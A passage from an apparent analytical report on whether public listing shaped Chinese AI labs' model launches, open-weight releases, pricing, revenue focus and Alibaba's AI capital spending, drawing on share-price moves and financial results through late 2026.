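MiniMax's M3 is better evidence that a launch can hurt a company's share price. TMTPost attributes the fall of more than 15% in MiniMax's shares to M3's disappointing results on several key measures. The Hang Seng Tech Index rose 1.65% on 1 June, but Zhipu also fell more than 8%, according to headlines listed with 黄's *恒生科技指数跌2.24%，大型科网股普跌，半导体板块下挫，建滔积层板涨超7%* (2026). Roughly half of MiniMax's fall was therefore shared with its closest listed rival, and M3 may have caused the rest.

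GLM-5.3 beat its predecessor on every major test that Zhipu published, yet Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 16% during trading on 18 August, two trading days after the launch. According to the Chinese portal Sina, MiniMax's shares fell more than 13% the same day, which suggests that most of Zhipu's fall had little to do with GLM-5.3.

These cases suggest that shareholder pressure doesn't always speed up launches. A firm planning to sell shares has a reason to release an excellent model first, but it may do better to delay a mediocre one, because an unflattering comparison could lower the price it gets for the shares.

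### Whether listing made launches more frequent

| Lab | Before or around January 2026 | Average gap | Later in 2026 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (listed January 2026) | GLM-4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 74 days | GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | 61 days |
| MiniMax (listed January 2026) | M1, M2, M2.1 | 95 days | M2.5, M2.7, M3, M4 | 98 days |
| Moonshot (private) | Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 | 100 days | K2.5, K2.6, K3, K3.1 Pro | about 87 days |
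| DeepSeek (private) | R1, V3.1, V3.2 | 158 days | V3.2, V4 | 144 days |

The table counts numbered language models and excludes smaller versions and video models. Zhipu launched models somewhat faster after listing, but Moonshot, which had not listed, sped up by almost as large a proportion. MiniMax's pace hardly changed. Each period has only one to three gaps between launches, so one early or late model could reverse any of these differences.

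By 5 December, Zhipu had gone 113 days without releasing a successor to GLM-5.3, its longest gap since GLM-4.5. Its share price fell steeply during those months. If a low share price pushes managers to rush out a new flagship, Zhipu's managers either resisted that pressure or had no model ready.

The private labs launched models at different rates. Moonshot launched one roughly every three months, about as often as MiniMax, while DeepSeek was much slower. DeepSeek's pace fits the idea that a founder without public shareholders can wait, but Moonshot has no public shareholders either and launched much more often.

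Version numbers are also a poor measure of effort. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training on tasks such as long software projects. That training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 4.6 to 28.3. A lab short of chips can launch more often this way than by training each model from scratch. If MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 do not count as new models, the gaps between its launches become much longer, at 217 days from M2 to M3 and 185 from M3 to M4.

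### Launches before share sales, results and lock-up dates

Model launches coincided most closely with stock-market events just before the two start-ups listed. Zhipu launched GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025 and MiniMax launched M2.1 the next day, each 17 days before its first day of trading. Investors could therefore consider a new model from each company when deciding whether to buy shares in the IPOs. But GLM-4.7 came 83 days after GLM-4.6, which was about Zhipu's usual interval, so Zhipu may have launched it then even without an IPO.

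A high share price or good publicity would have helped Zhipu on several dates after it listed. It published annual results on 31 March, faced a lock-up expiry and launched a placement on 8 July, had half-year results due by the end of August, and sold more shares in September. The 30 days before each of these dates cover roughly 40% of the time from its listing to the end of September. Three of its four launches fell within those periods: GLM-5.1 (which reached subscribers in late March), GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

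That pattern could easily be chance, although it looks like planning. Zhipu has so many financial dates that if it had launched four models on random days, three or more would have fallen within those periods about 18% of the time.

GLM-5.2 has the most suspicious timing, because the lock-up expiry and the placement both came 25 days after its launch. But the exact day suggests that Zhipu wanted to win over Anthropic's stranded customers quickly. It opened the model on a Saturday, to subscribers only, with the API and the weights to follow. A staged launch would make sense for that purpose, and Zhipu is unlikely to have known months ahead that the US government would act that weekend. The lock-up may still have influenced the choice of month.

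MiniMax's timing fits the theory less well. M3 launched 38 days before the company's July lock-up expiry, and the shares fell. MiniMax released H3 on 31 July, three weeks after its big share and bond sale, too late to raise the price investors paid. M4 came 36 days before the lock-up on the founders' shares was due to end in January 2027. That is a reason to watch what the founders sell, but weak evidence about why MiniMax launched M4 when it did.

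### Whether firms publish weights to lift the share price

Private labs, which have no share price to raise, have published some of the most important open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. TMTPost describes K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the first open-weight model of its size and ranks it above every other open model at the time.

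Zhipu and MiniMax were also publishing model weights before they listed. Zhipu released GLM-130B in 2022 and GLM-4.5 in July 2025, and MiniMax released M1 and M2 in 2025. H3, which TMTPost treats as MiniMax's entry into open source, was only the company's first open model for generating video and other media. Listing therefore cannot have led either firm to start publishing weights, though it may have given both another reason to continue.

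Baidu changed its policy on releasing weights while its listing stayed the same. In 2024 Robin Li argued that closed models were better. Twenty-five days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Baidu announced that it would publish Ernie 4.5's weights. Competition from an excellent free model explains that timing far better than shareholder pressure does. Baidu then kept Ernie 5.0 closed later in 2025, which suggests that the policy change was tactical.

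Competition also seems to have driven the release of H3, which TMTPost calls a reluctant response to changes in the industry. According to TMTPost, MiniMax wanted outside developers and chipmakers to help the model run well on Chinese chips. It also needed a foothold in a video market dominated by ByteDance's closed Seedance model, and had fewer users than ByteDance and no large video platform of its own.

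Despite these comparisons, a broader version of the publicity argument is still plausible. Labs may well publish weights partly to attract capital, but they would have that reason with or without a listing. Private labs also need to impress investors, and a popular open model can help them raise money at a higher valuation. DeepSeek and Moonshot both raised large sums in 2026.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, gave a less commercial explanation in a letter to staff on 11 July. He wrote that advanced AI should not belong to a few people or be withdrawn at any moment under a few rules, and that real safety comes from public scrutiny. The letter came three days after Zhipu launched its placement and reached the press within a day, so Tang had reason to expect investors to read it. His argument about withdrawal also had obvious appeal to customers who had just lost access to Anthropic's models.

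Government support makes openness more attractive for every Chinese lab. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promised support for open-source communities. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) lists a growing presence in open-source ecosystems among the advantages drawing international investors to Chinese developers. This support can help explain why so many Chinese firms publish weights, but not why Alibaba and Zhipu treated their latest flagships differently, since both operate under the same national policy.

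Limited chip supply may matter more, because a lab that cannot get enough chips to serve every customer loses no revenue when a customer it would have turned away runs the published weights elsewhere. Foreign hosts can use advanced Nvidia chips that Chinese firms struggle to buy. Publishing weights also encourages Chinese chipmakers to adapt their hardware to the model. Zhipu was already running GLM-5.2 for its own customers on several Chinese computing platforms when it released the weights, according to 钛媒体's *智谱开源GLM-5.2国产算力全面适配，大涨16%*.

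If chip shortages are an important reason for openness, labs should keep more of their best models closed as they obtain more computing power. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max fits that prediction, since the company makes its own chips and has more servers than the start-ups. Zhipu will be a better test, because it raised billions for computing power in 2026 and has published the weights of its flagships for years. If it keeps its next flagship closed, the new chips and the pressure to earn more from each customer would both be plausible reasons. Moonshot would be the obvious lab to compare it with, because it faces similar competition but is not yet listed.

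## Pricing and the pressure to show revenue

Zhipu and MiniMax make losses, so investors cannot value them from their profits. Investors usually take annual recurring revenue (ARR), in practice the latest month's recurring revenue times twelve, and apply a multiple to it. At a multiple of 30, a company with ARR of US$1 billion is worth US$30 billion. Fast growth justifies a higher multiple because future revenue will be much larger than today's. A high gross margin also justifies a higher multiple. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for these firms are mostly computing power.

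ARR multiplies a single month's sales by 12, so one strong month can raise a company's valuation considerably. If a company is valued at 30 times ARR, an extra US$10 million of sales in the month it reports adds US$120 million to its ARR and US$3.6 billion to its valuation, even if those customers never return. Stein's model predicts that managers will try to inflate a figure like this, for example by running a promotion just before they report it.

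### How much growth Zhipu's share price assumed

Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,645 on 13 July 2026, which valued the company at about HK$766 billion, according to DoNews. That is roughly US$98 billion, or 900 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. It is also about 98 times Zhipu's annual recurring revenue, which had just reached US$1 billion, according to TMTPost's *5个月10倍*.

The revenue Zhipu would need in five years to justify that price is

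R = V × (1 + r)⁵ / m

where V is the company's value today, r is the yearly return investors want and m is the multiple of revenue at which the company will trade by then. Suppose investors want 15% a year. Suppose also that Zhipu will be a mature company that keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and is worth 20 times that profit, or six times revenue. R is then about US$33 billion, so revenue would have to double every year for five years. It would end up at about 70% of the annual rate that TMTPost gives for Anthropic in June 2026.

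These assumptions are generous, because Zhipu's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 26.4%. It could not have kept 30% of its revenue as profit even if it had spent nothing on research, marketing or administration.

By 24 November the shares had fallen to HK$319, according to 张贝贝 (2026) in *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？*. With the shares then in issue, that price valued Zhipu at about US$20 billion, or 11 times its early-September ARR of US$1.8 billion. On the same assumptions, revenue would need to grow only about 30% a year to justify this valuation. The share price had fallen 81% since July, while ARR had risen 80%.

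Investors had become much less willing to pay for the same revenue, so managers could beat their revenue targets and still see the share price fall. In September the bank Jefferies raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2029 by 37% to 119%, but cut its target share price from HK$1,299.80 to HK$1,183.79, according to TMTPost. It had lowered the multiple for Zhipu's API business from 50 times ARR to 30. TMTPost attributed the lower multiple to more model developers planning to list and to cheap rival models making any technical lead short-lived.

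ARR can also fall quickly. Jefferies estimated that two customers supplied at least 31% of Zhipu's ARR, so losing either would reduce it substantially. Zhipu's guidance is for ARR of US$3 billion at the end of 2026, but the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) points out that ARR is not the same as the revenue in a company's accounts. If the monthly figures are sound and Zhipu meets its target, it should report revenue of about US$1 billion for the second half of 2026. The annual results, due by the end of March 2027, will show whether it reached that figure.

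### Results since the listings

The table shows both firms' results for the first half of each year, in millions of US dollars. Zhipu's figures come from Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* and are converted at about 6.72 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax's figures come from its interim announcement. The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, listing costs and accounting charges on some financial instruments.

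| | Zhipu 2025 | Zhipu 2026 | MiniMax 2025 | MiniMax 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28 | 142 | 30 | 117 |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 237 | 317 | 124 | 297 |
| Net loss | 351 | 308 | 402 | 358 |
| Adjusted loss | 261 | 292 | 139 | 293 |

Both firms reported smaller net losses, mainly because their IPOs ended most of the accounting charges on early investors' shares. But their adjusted losses grew by 12% at Zhipu and 111% at MiniMax.

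Revenue kept rising quickly after June. Zhipu's ARR for August was US$1.6 billion, according to 财新's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), which implies it took in almost as much that month as in the first half of the year. MiniMax's ARR passed US$150 million by February, according to Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts*, and US$800 million in August.

Zhipu's gross margin nearly halved because its sales shifted to a less profitable business. In early 2025 it earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, at a margin of 59%. A year later, 86.5% of revenue came from its online platform and API, where the margin had risen from about zero to 24.6%.

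MiniMax's gross margin in the first six months after its IPO was higher than a year earlier, but almost half of the margin it had reached in the second half of 2025 was gone. The company's annual report gives gross profit of US$20.1 million on revenue of US$79.0 million for 2025, and subtracting the first half leaves a margin of about 34% for the second half.

Zhipu cut its sales and marketing spending by 15% and MiniMax by 18%, and neither start-up cut research to reduce its losses. Stein's model would predict research cuts if investors cared mainly about current profit, but investors in both firms were watching growth.

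### Price rises and cuts

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| February | Zhipu raises coding subscriptions by at least 30% and overseas API prices by 67% to 100% | Zhipu +29% on the launch of GLM-5 |
| 22 May | DeepSeek makes a 75% cut to V4-Pro's price permanent | – |
| 1 June | MiniMax launches M3 at twice its predecessor's API price | MiniMax −15.7% |
| About 8 June | MiniMax permanently halves M3's price | MiniMax −28% in the week to 8 June |
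| Late August | Zhipu launches GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price | – |
| 10 September | DeepSeek launches V4.1 Flash and cuts Flash prices again | Zhipu −10.3%, MiniMax −9.0% |
| 19 October | MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash, saying it costs 70% less to use | MiniMax at a record low the next day |
| 2 December | Zhipu opens GLM-5.4's API at its predecessor's price | – |

The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the February price changes, and Caixin (财新) reported the October launch in *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). Dashes mark missing information.

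Zhipu, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology, said that by March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. DoNews reported that usage had still grown by 400%. Zhipu presented this to shareholders as proof that the developer of the best model has "the pricing power".

A shortage of computing power explains the price rise at least as well as pressure to show revenue does. From February, demand exceeded what Zhipu's chips could serve, and for months it sold only 500 new coding subscriptions a day, according to Wallstreetcn. After GLM-5.2 launched in June, Zhipu could serve only about a tenth of the traffic, and other companies hosting the open weights handled most of the rest. A firm with more customers than it can serve loses few sales by charging more, whether or not it is listed. The growth in usage also does not show that customers ignored the price, because a new model and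 the popularity of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, had raised demand at the same time.

Zhipu's later usage and price figures also imply more revenue growth than it had. It told investors in August that usage had risen more than fortyfold since the start of the year and that its average API price had roughly doubled, which together would imply that revenue rose about eightyfold. But Zhipu's API business earned about 27 million yuan a month in the second half of 2025, and the whole company earned about 900 million in August, so revenue rose about 33-fold at most. Zhipu must have sold much of the extra usage for far less than the average API price, probably through subscriptions. That would also help explain why the API margin rose by only about two percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, despite the price rises.

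MiniMax's price rise went much worse. The company doubled its prices per million tokens, from 2.1 to 4.2 yuan for input and from 8.4 to 16.8 yuan for output, according to 青风 (2026) in *MiniMax的黑色6月*. It also raised the price of its cheapest monthly plan from 29 to 49 yuan and began charging by the token instead of by the request, without warning customers. One user calculated that the same monthly usage would cost 175 yuan instead of 49. MiniMax apologised that evening and offered extra usage the next day. It halved M3's price about a week after launch, according to Huxiu.

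青风 blames MiniMax's price rise for the fall in its shares on 1 June, though M3's test results may also have contributed. The shares fell sharply again when MiniMax reversed the increase, so its managers could not clearly tell from the share price what to charge. Investors could see a high price as a threat to growth and a low one as a threat to margins.

DeepSeek's September cut lowered off-peak prices to 1 yuan per million tokens of new input and 4 yuan for output. Input the model had already processed cost only 0.02 yuan, so customers using the same number of tokens could pay very different amounts. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell on the day of the cut. Zhipu was also about to complete a US$5 billion sale of shares and bonds, which could explain part of its fall but not MiniMax's.

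Investors continued to sell as the price war spread. By 25 September, Zhipu's market value had fallen back to about HK$300 billion and leading developers in China and abroad were cutting prices, according to Eastmoney's *智谱创调整新低市值跌回3000亿港元 大模型赛道掀新一轮降价潮* (2026). On 22 October, MiniMax closed below its IPO price for the first time, at HK$160.70, according to Eastmoney.

### Whether shareholders, rivals or chips set prices

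Rivals had the clearest influence on price cuts. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had made their models much cheaper in the ten days before MiniMax raised its prices, which left M3 looking expensive. Developers can also switch suppliers easily. TMTPost notes that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba all accept requests in the same format, so a developer can switch by replacing an access key and a web address and then testing the new model. A private lab would have faced the same pressure as MiniMax to back down from a price rise.

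A lab can start a price war without public shareholders, as DeepSeek did. It cut prices even though its planned listing should have given it a reason to show higher revenue. This fits Liang's statement to investors that DeepSeek had chosen not to maximise profit. However, DeepSeek may also have wanted more users before its IPO, so the cuts do not prove that it was indifferent to investors.

The cost and supply of chips affected both listed and private developers. DeepSeek charged twice as much at busy times, a common way to manage limited capacity. Huxiu reported that the American firm Baseten expected the hourly rent for an advanced Nvidia chip to rise from US$2.63 to US$5.10 in October. Zhipu raised prices while it was short of chips, and launched GLM-5.3-Flash once it could run a model on a large cluster of Chinese chips.

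Chip costs explain MiniMax's June price rise less well. According to a column by 锦缎 on the news portal ifeng, the company said that M3 needed only a twentieth as much computation per token as its predecessor when handling very long inputs. MiniMax raised prices one day after announcing its plan to list in Shanghai and 38 days before its lock-up expiry, a time when better margins would have been especially useful. The timing suggests that investor pressure may have played a part, but a private lab losing as much money might also have raised prices.

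Zhipu's pricing of GLM-5.4 is evidence against strong shareholder control. Zhipu kept the price of the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), although the new model may cost more to run. It runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each answer passes through 106 layers. If running costs rise in proportion, each token costs about 36% more to produce, which would wipe out the first-half API margin unless Zhipu has cut its costs since. 张贝贝 names the falling gross margin as one reason for the long slide in Zhipu's shares. Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 after trading closed on 23 November, 101 days after GLM-5.3, and its shares fell 6.2% the next day.

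Shareholder pressure is easier to see in what firms promise. Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in July that the company would not pursue short-term monetisation for two years. In September, Zhipu raised its year-end ARR target from US$2.4 billion to US$3 billion after new financing eased its chip shortage, as Li (2026) reports in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*. Its shares rose 5.9% on 16 September, the day of the analyst call, and another 2.8% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). To meet the target, Zhipu would have to increase its monthly revenue from early September's level by about 16% a month.

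Zhipu also changed the terms of its open-weight releases. It published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use a model commercially. For its newest models, cloud companies with revenue above US$10 billion need a safety review and a commercial licence before they can sell access, according to Wallstreetcn. Several have agreed to share their revenue with Zhipu from October 2026, in time to count towards the year-end target. Zhipu had a good reason to make this change even without shareholder pressure, because other hosts had been serving most of GLM-5.2's traffic. But the change shows that a firm under pressure for revenue can restrict who may use its weights for free and still publish them.

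### From consumer apps to coding tools

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) grows when customers pay for a product by the month or by the token. A free chat app with millions of users adds nothing to ARR, and the cost of answering their questions adds to losses. Programmers, by contrast, use huge numbers of tokens and can often justify the expense by the working time they save. Managers who want to raise ARR therefore have a reason to use their scarce chips for coding tools and agents.

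MiniMax's revenue shifted toward developers and businesses after it listed. Its platform for these customers brought in 63.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30.3% a year earlier, and management said business customers supplied about 80% of August's ARR. Consumer spending on its apps also doubled, to US$42.6 million, but business revenue grew eightfold.

MiniMax had begun looking beyond its consumer apps for revenue before its IPO. Growth in revenue from those apps slowed from 181% in the first nine months of 2025 to 82% in the last quarter, according to Huxiu. Regulation gave the company another reason to look elsewhere. Its companion app, Talkie (Xingye in China), was its largest single source of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. From 15 July 2026, Chinese rules barred companies from offering virtual companions to minors and required closer checks on apps that form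 emotional bonds with users.

Zhipu chose to focus on coding in early 2025, about a year before it listed. Tang later said DeepSeek's R1 model had largely ended the contest to build a better chatbot, so Zhipu bet on coding and reasoning instead. The success of a private rival explains the decision better than shareholder pressure does. Zhipu was also never mainly a consumer business. Moonshot, which is also private, released a coding model called K2.7 Code in June 2026.

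Listing may still make it harder for a start-up to go back to consumer apps. A new app could have to be free for years before it earned much, and investors would see the cost in the company's next results. A private lab's backers might accept that more readily, although venture funds also need a return eventually.

### How Alibaba explains the Qwen app's losses

Alibaba, by contrast, has spent heavily on a consumer app. Its AI lab and applications unit, which develops the Qwen models and runs the Qwen app and office tools, had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of 10.5 billion, according to 饶. A year earlier the loss was 3.4 billion. Alibaba told investors that the loss had grown because of investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app.

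Investors cannot tell how much of that loss comes from the app, because the unit's results also include the cost of developing models. The full loss equaled about 27% of the 38.9 billion yuan that Alibaba's e-commerce business earned that quarter.

Alibaba justifies the spending partly by what the Qwen app could do for its shops. Management said that 250 million people had first tried AI-assisted shopping through the app, which also handles travel, local services and office work. This supports the case that the app can bring in shoppers, but 饶 notes that Alibaba still has to show how often those people complete a purchase. A privately owned company with a large shopping business might make the same investment for the same reason.

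Reporting its AI unit separately also helps Alibaba, because investors can value the shopping and cloud businesses on their profits and treat the AI unit's losses as an investment. Stein similarly thought a research business might benefit from separation. Separate reporting may also make the cloud business look better, because some of the growth in its AI revenue comes from computing power bought by Alibaba's own AI lab, which adds to the AI unit's losses.

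Alibaba's AI unit reduced its loss from 13.9 billion yuan in the second quarter to 10.5 billion in the third, but the company stayed in consumer AI. In October it launched Qwen Go!, a personal agent that carries out tasks across online services.

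## Alibaba's multi-year AI budget and how investors reacted

Alibaba spends several times as much on data centres as it loses on the Qwen app. Its capex for the third quarter of 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan, almost five times its AI unit's loss. Shareholders had expected heavy spending since February 2025, when Alibaba published a minimum budget for the next three years. Because that budget is public, anyone can compare what managers told investors with what they then spent, and check whether a falling share price changed either.

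### The pledge of February 2025

On 24 February 2025, Alibaba announced plans to invest "at least RMB380 billion", about US$53 billion, in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous decade, according to its press release (Alibaba, 2025). It was nearly 12 times the cloud business's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Chen in *Alibaba Sinks After CEO Says Chinese Firm Will Invest USD52 Billion*. Without growth, the business would have needed about three years to bring in that much revenue.

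Alibaba did not say in the announcement when the three years began or which projects would get the money. Chief executive Eddie Wu clarified the same day that the 380 billion covered only infrastructure, Chen reported, though Alibaba would also invest in AI models and applications and in bringing AI into its existing businesses. The pledge therefore set no minimum for model research or safety work.

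Alibaba's multi-year AI budget was not legally binding, so shareholders could not make the company spend the money. Alibaba filed it as a voluntary announcement and attached the "safe harbor" wording that protects American-listed firms from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. It also accepted no duty to update the figure unless the law required it. Shareholders would have struggled to win damages if Alibaba had spent less.

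Alibaba had made a similar pledge in April 2020, when it said it would put 200 billion yuan into cloud infrastructure over three years (Huang, 2020, *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud*). That was about half of its revenue for the 2019 financial year. The 2025 pledge was nearly twice as large in yuan but smaller as a share of annual revenue, at roughly two-fifths.

Alibaba promised further spending in September 2025, and in November it told investors that the total might exceed the planned 380 billion, depending on supply and demand, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. The finance chief, Toby Xu, warned in the November results that short-term profit would fluctuate because Alibaba was "re-investing our profits and free cash flow".

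### What Alibaba has spent since

The table starts with the April to June 2025 quarter, the first full quarter after the pledge and the first of Alibaba's financial year. Figures are in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | Capex | Total so far | Free cash flow | Net profit | Adjusted net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | 38.7 | −18.8 | 42.4 | 33.5 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | 70.2 | −21.8 | about 20.6 | about 10.4 |
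| October–December 2025 | about 24.7 | 94.9 | +11.3 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| January–March 2026 | about 26.7 | 121.6 | about −17.3 | – | – |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | 189.3 | −44.7 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 239.7 | −34.5 | 64.4 | 19.9 |

Most figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) and *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The latest quarter's figures come from 凤凰网 and 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The two capex figures marked "about" are operating cash flow minus free cash flow, and the January–March figures also rely on subtracting earlier quarters from the full-year totals Alibaba published in May. The profits marked "about" are calculated from reported growth rates. Adjusted profit excludes investment gains and losses, share-based pay and some write-downs.

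By the end of September 2026, halfway through the three years, Alibaba had spent about 240 billion yuan, or 63% of the pledge. Wu said in August 2026 that Alibaba had spent half of the 380 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). The table's total for June is almost exactly half, which supports counting from April 2025. The article dates the plan to 2026–29 and says Alibaba had spent the half "this year", but capex for the first six months of 2026 was only about 94 billion. The article probably confuses calendar years with financial years.

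The total slightly overstates progress because it covers the whole company, while the pledge covers only AI and cloud infrastructure. In November 2025, Xu put AI and cloud capex over the previous four quarters at about 120 billion yuan, or roughly 95% of the company's total capex of about 127 billion. If that share held, about 227 billion yuan of the spending to September 2026 counts towards the pledge, which still puts Alibaba ahead of schedule.

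Alibaba's spending has been very uneven. A steady pace would be 31.7 billion yuan a quarter, but Alibaba spent less than that in three of the first four quarters, then almost half of the total in the next two. It attributes the jump partly to purchasing cycles and to demand from AI agents, which need more ordinary processors as well as AI chips. It also cites higher prices for chip components, so some of the extra money counted toward the pledge without buying more computing power.

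If capex stayed at its July–September level, Alibaba would pass 380 billion in the second quarter of 2027 and reach about 543 billion by March 2028.

### The effect on cash and profit

From April 2025 to June 2026, Alibaba's operations generated 99 billion yuan in cash, just over half its capex. By the end of September 2026, its total free cash outflow since the pledge had reached about 126 billion yuan.

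At first, Alibaba's free cash flow fell more because of quick commerce, which delivers meals and groceries within about an hour, than because of AI. Alibaba was paying heavy subsidies in 2025 to win customers for the service, and listed it before cloud infrastructure when explaining the fall in free cash flow for July to September. In the following quarter, free cash flow was 28 billion lower than a year earlier even though capex had fallen by about 7 billion.

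By the spring of 2026 this had reversed. Operating cash flow for April to June was 11% higher than a year before, but the outflow after capital expenditure more than doubled. From then on, objections to the outflow were mainly objections to spending on data centres.

Capex reduces profit only gradually, through yearly depreciation, so most of the cost of Alibaba's new servers has yet to appear in its profits. Net profit for April to June 2026 fell by 32 billion yuan from a year earlier. The gap between Alibaba's profit before and after depreciation suggests that depreciation rose by only about 5 billion, from 6.9 billion to 11.8 billion, although news reports blamed AI infrastructure for the fall in profit. The loss at the AI lab and applications unit grew by twice as much as depreciation did. Write-downs and other one-off charges added nearly 9 billion to the fall, and smaller investment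 gains explain much of the rest.

Net profit tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the next quarter, but this time it overstated Alibaba's performance, because investment gains contributed 73.3 billion yuan before tax and other costs. Adjusted profit was about 25% below the 26.6 billion yuan that analysts expected, by 凤凰网's calculation.

### When the shares rose and fell

| Date | What investors learned about spending | Next move in the shares |
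|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | Heavy AI investment planned, no exact figure | Hong Kong +14% |
| 24 February 2025 | At least 380 billion yuan over three years | New York −10.2% |
| 15 May 2025 | Quarterly capex down from about 32 to about 25 billion | New York about −8% |
| 29 August 2025 | Capex up to 38.7 billion | New York about +13% |
| 24 September 2025 | Promise to spend more than planned | Hong Kong about +9% |
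| 25 November 2025 | Capex of 31.5 billion; plan might be exceeded | New York about −2% |
| 19 March 2026 | Capex of about 24.7 billion | – |
| 13 May 2026 | Capex of about 26.7 billion | – |
| 20 August 2026 | Capex of 67.7 billion | New York more than −3% |
| 19 November 2026 | Capex of 50.5 billion; long-term plans might shrink | New York −1.3%; Hong Kong +2.4% the next morning |

Alibaba said with its February 2025 results that it would invest in AI, but gave no exact figure until the following Monday, according to The News' *Alibaba to invest more than $52 billion in AI*. The first two rows show that the shares rose before the figure came out and fell afterwards, as though investors liked the strategy but not the amount Alibaba planned to spend.

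The fall removed about US$34 billion from Alibaba's market value, which seems too much for the pledge alone to explain. If the pledge were the only cause, investors must have expected Alibaba to waste almost two-thirds of the US$53 billion. But they had just pushed the shares to a three-year high, partly because of the company's AI prospects, according to Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025). On the Friday before the pledge, President Trump had also signed a memorandum calling for tighter limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which was bad news for any Chinese share traded in New York. In Hong Kong, the shares fell by as much as 7.9% on Tuesday but recovered more than half of that loss by early afternoon, Chen reported.

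For the rest of 2025, Alibaba's shares tended to do better when it spent more. They fell after the May results showed lower capex and jumped after the August results showed much higher capex. This is weak evidence that investors were reacting to capex, because revenue also missed forecasts in May and cloud growth also picked up in August.

A year later, Alibaba's shares fell in response to a much bigger increase in capex. *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (Chan, 2026) puts the fall at more than 3%. Cloud revenue was growing at 45%, faster than in August 2025, but adjusted profit had dropped by 38% and the cash outflow had more than doubled. The American market also fell that day, so the reaction to Alibaba's own news was probably smaller. Still, the contrast with the earlier reaction fits a shift among investors from wanting evidence of growth to wanting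 evidence that it would be profitable.

Wu tried to provide that evidence on the August call by predicting that Alibaba would break even on its AI capex within three years at its current average gross margin. For the 67.7 billion yuan spent in April to June, that would require a gross profit of about 23 billion yuan a year. Investors cannot check this prediction yet, and Bebchuk and Stole expect managers to invest too much in that situation. Alibaba's cloud and chip business had an adjusted operating margin of 14.5% in July to September, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier. These results are encouraging, but the business had barely begun to record depreciation on that year's purchases.

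### The 20-gigawatt target

On 22 September 2026, Alibaba set a goal of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (Zhang, 2026). Data-centre capacity is commonly measured in electrical power, and 20 gigawatts is roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Goldman Sachs and other forecasters put Alibaba's existing capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, so it would have to grow 22% to 31% a year to reach the goal. The same article cites a report that Microsoft plans to reach 38 gigawatts by 2032.

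The target changed how much investors expected Alibaba to spend. Citi raised its capex forecasts to 258 billion yuan for 2027, 283 billion for 2028 and 282 billion for 2029, 东方财富网 reported. Its earlier forecasts, calculated from the percentage increases, were about 228, 201 and 180 billion, so Citi had expected capex to decline after 2027 and now expected it to stay high. The new forecasts total 823 billion, more than twice the 2025 pledge, even though Citi assumed that partners would share the cost of the data centres.

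A capacity target is harder to meet than a budget, because Alibaba can meet a budget by paying more for the same chips but cannot reach 20 gigawatts without building or leasing the data centres. Within two months, however, Wu said Alibaba might have to lower the target.

### The November 2026 call

On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls. Companies would need licences to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres would need licences to offer Chinese customers substantial computing power (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Chinese firms had used foreign data centres to use chips they could not import.

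Alibaba reported its results three days later. On the earnings call, Wu said that the rule would affect the next year's products and services, and that cloud revenue would probably grow by 30% to 45% in 2027, down from 53% in the latest quarter. He said growth would return to 50% or more in 2028, once Alibaba had more Chinese chips. He also said that Alibaba might need to lower its 20-gigawatt target and that its capital spending plan would be affected, 财新网 reported.

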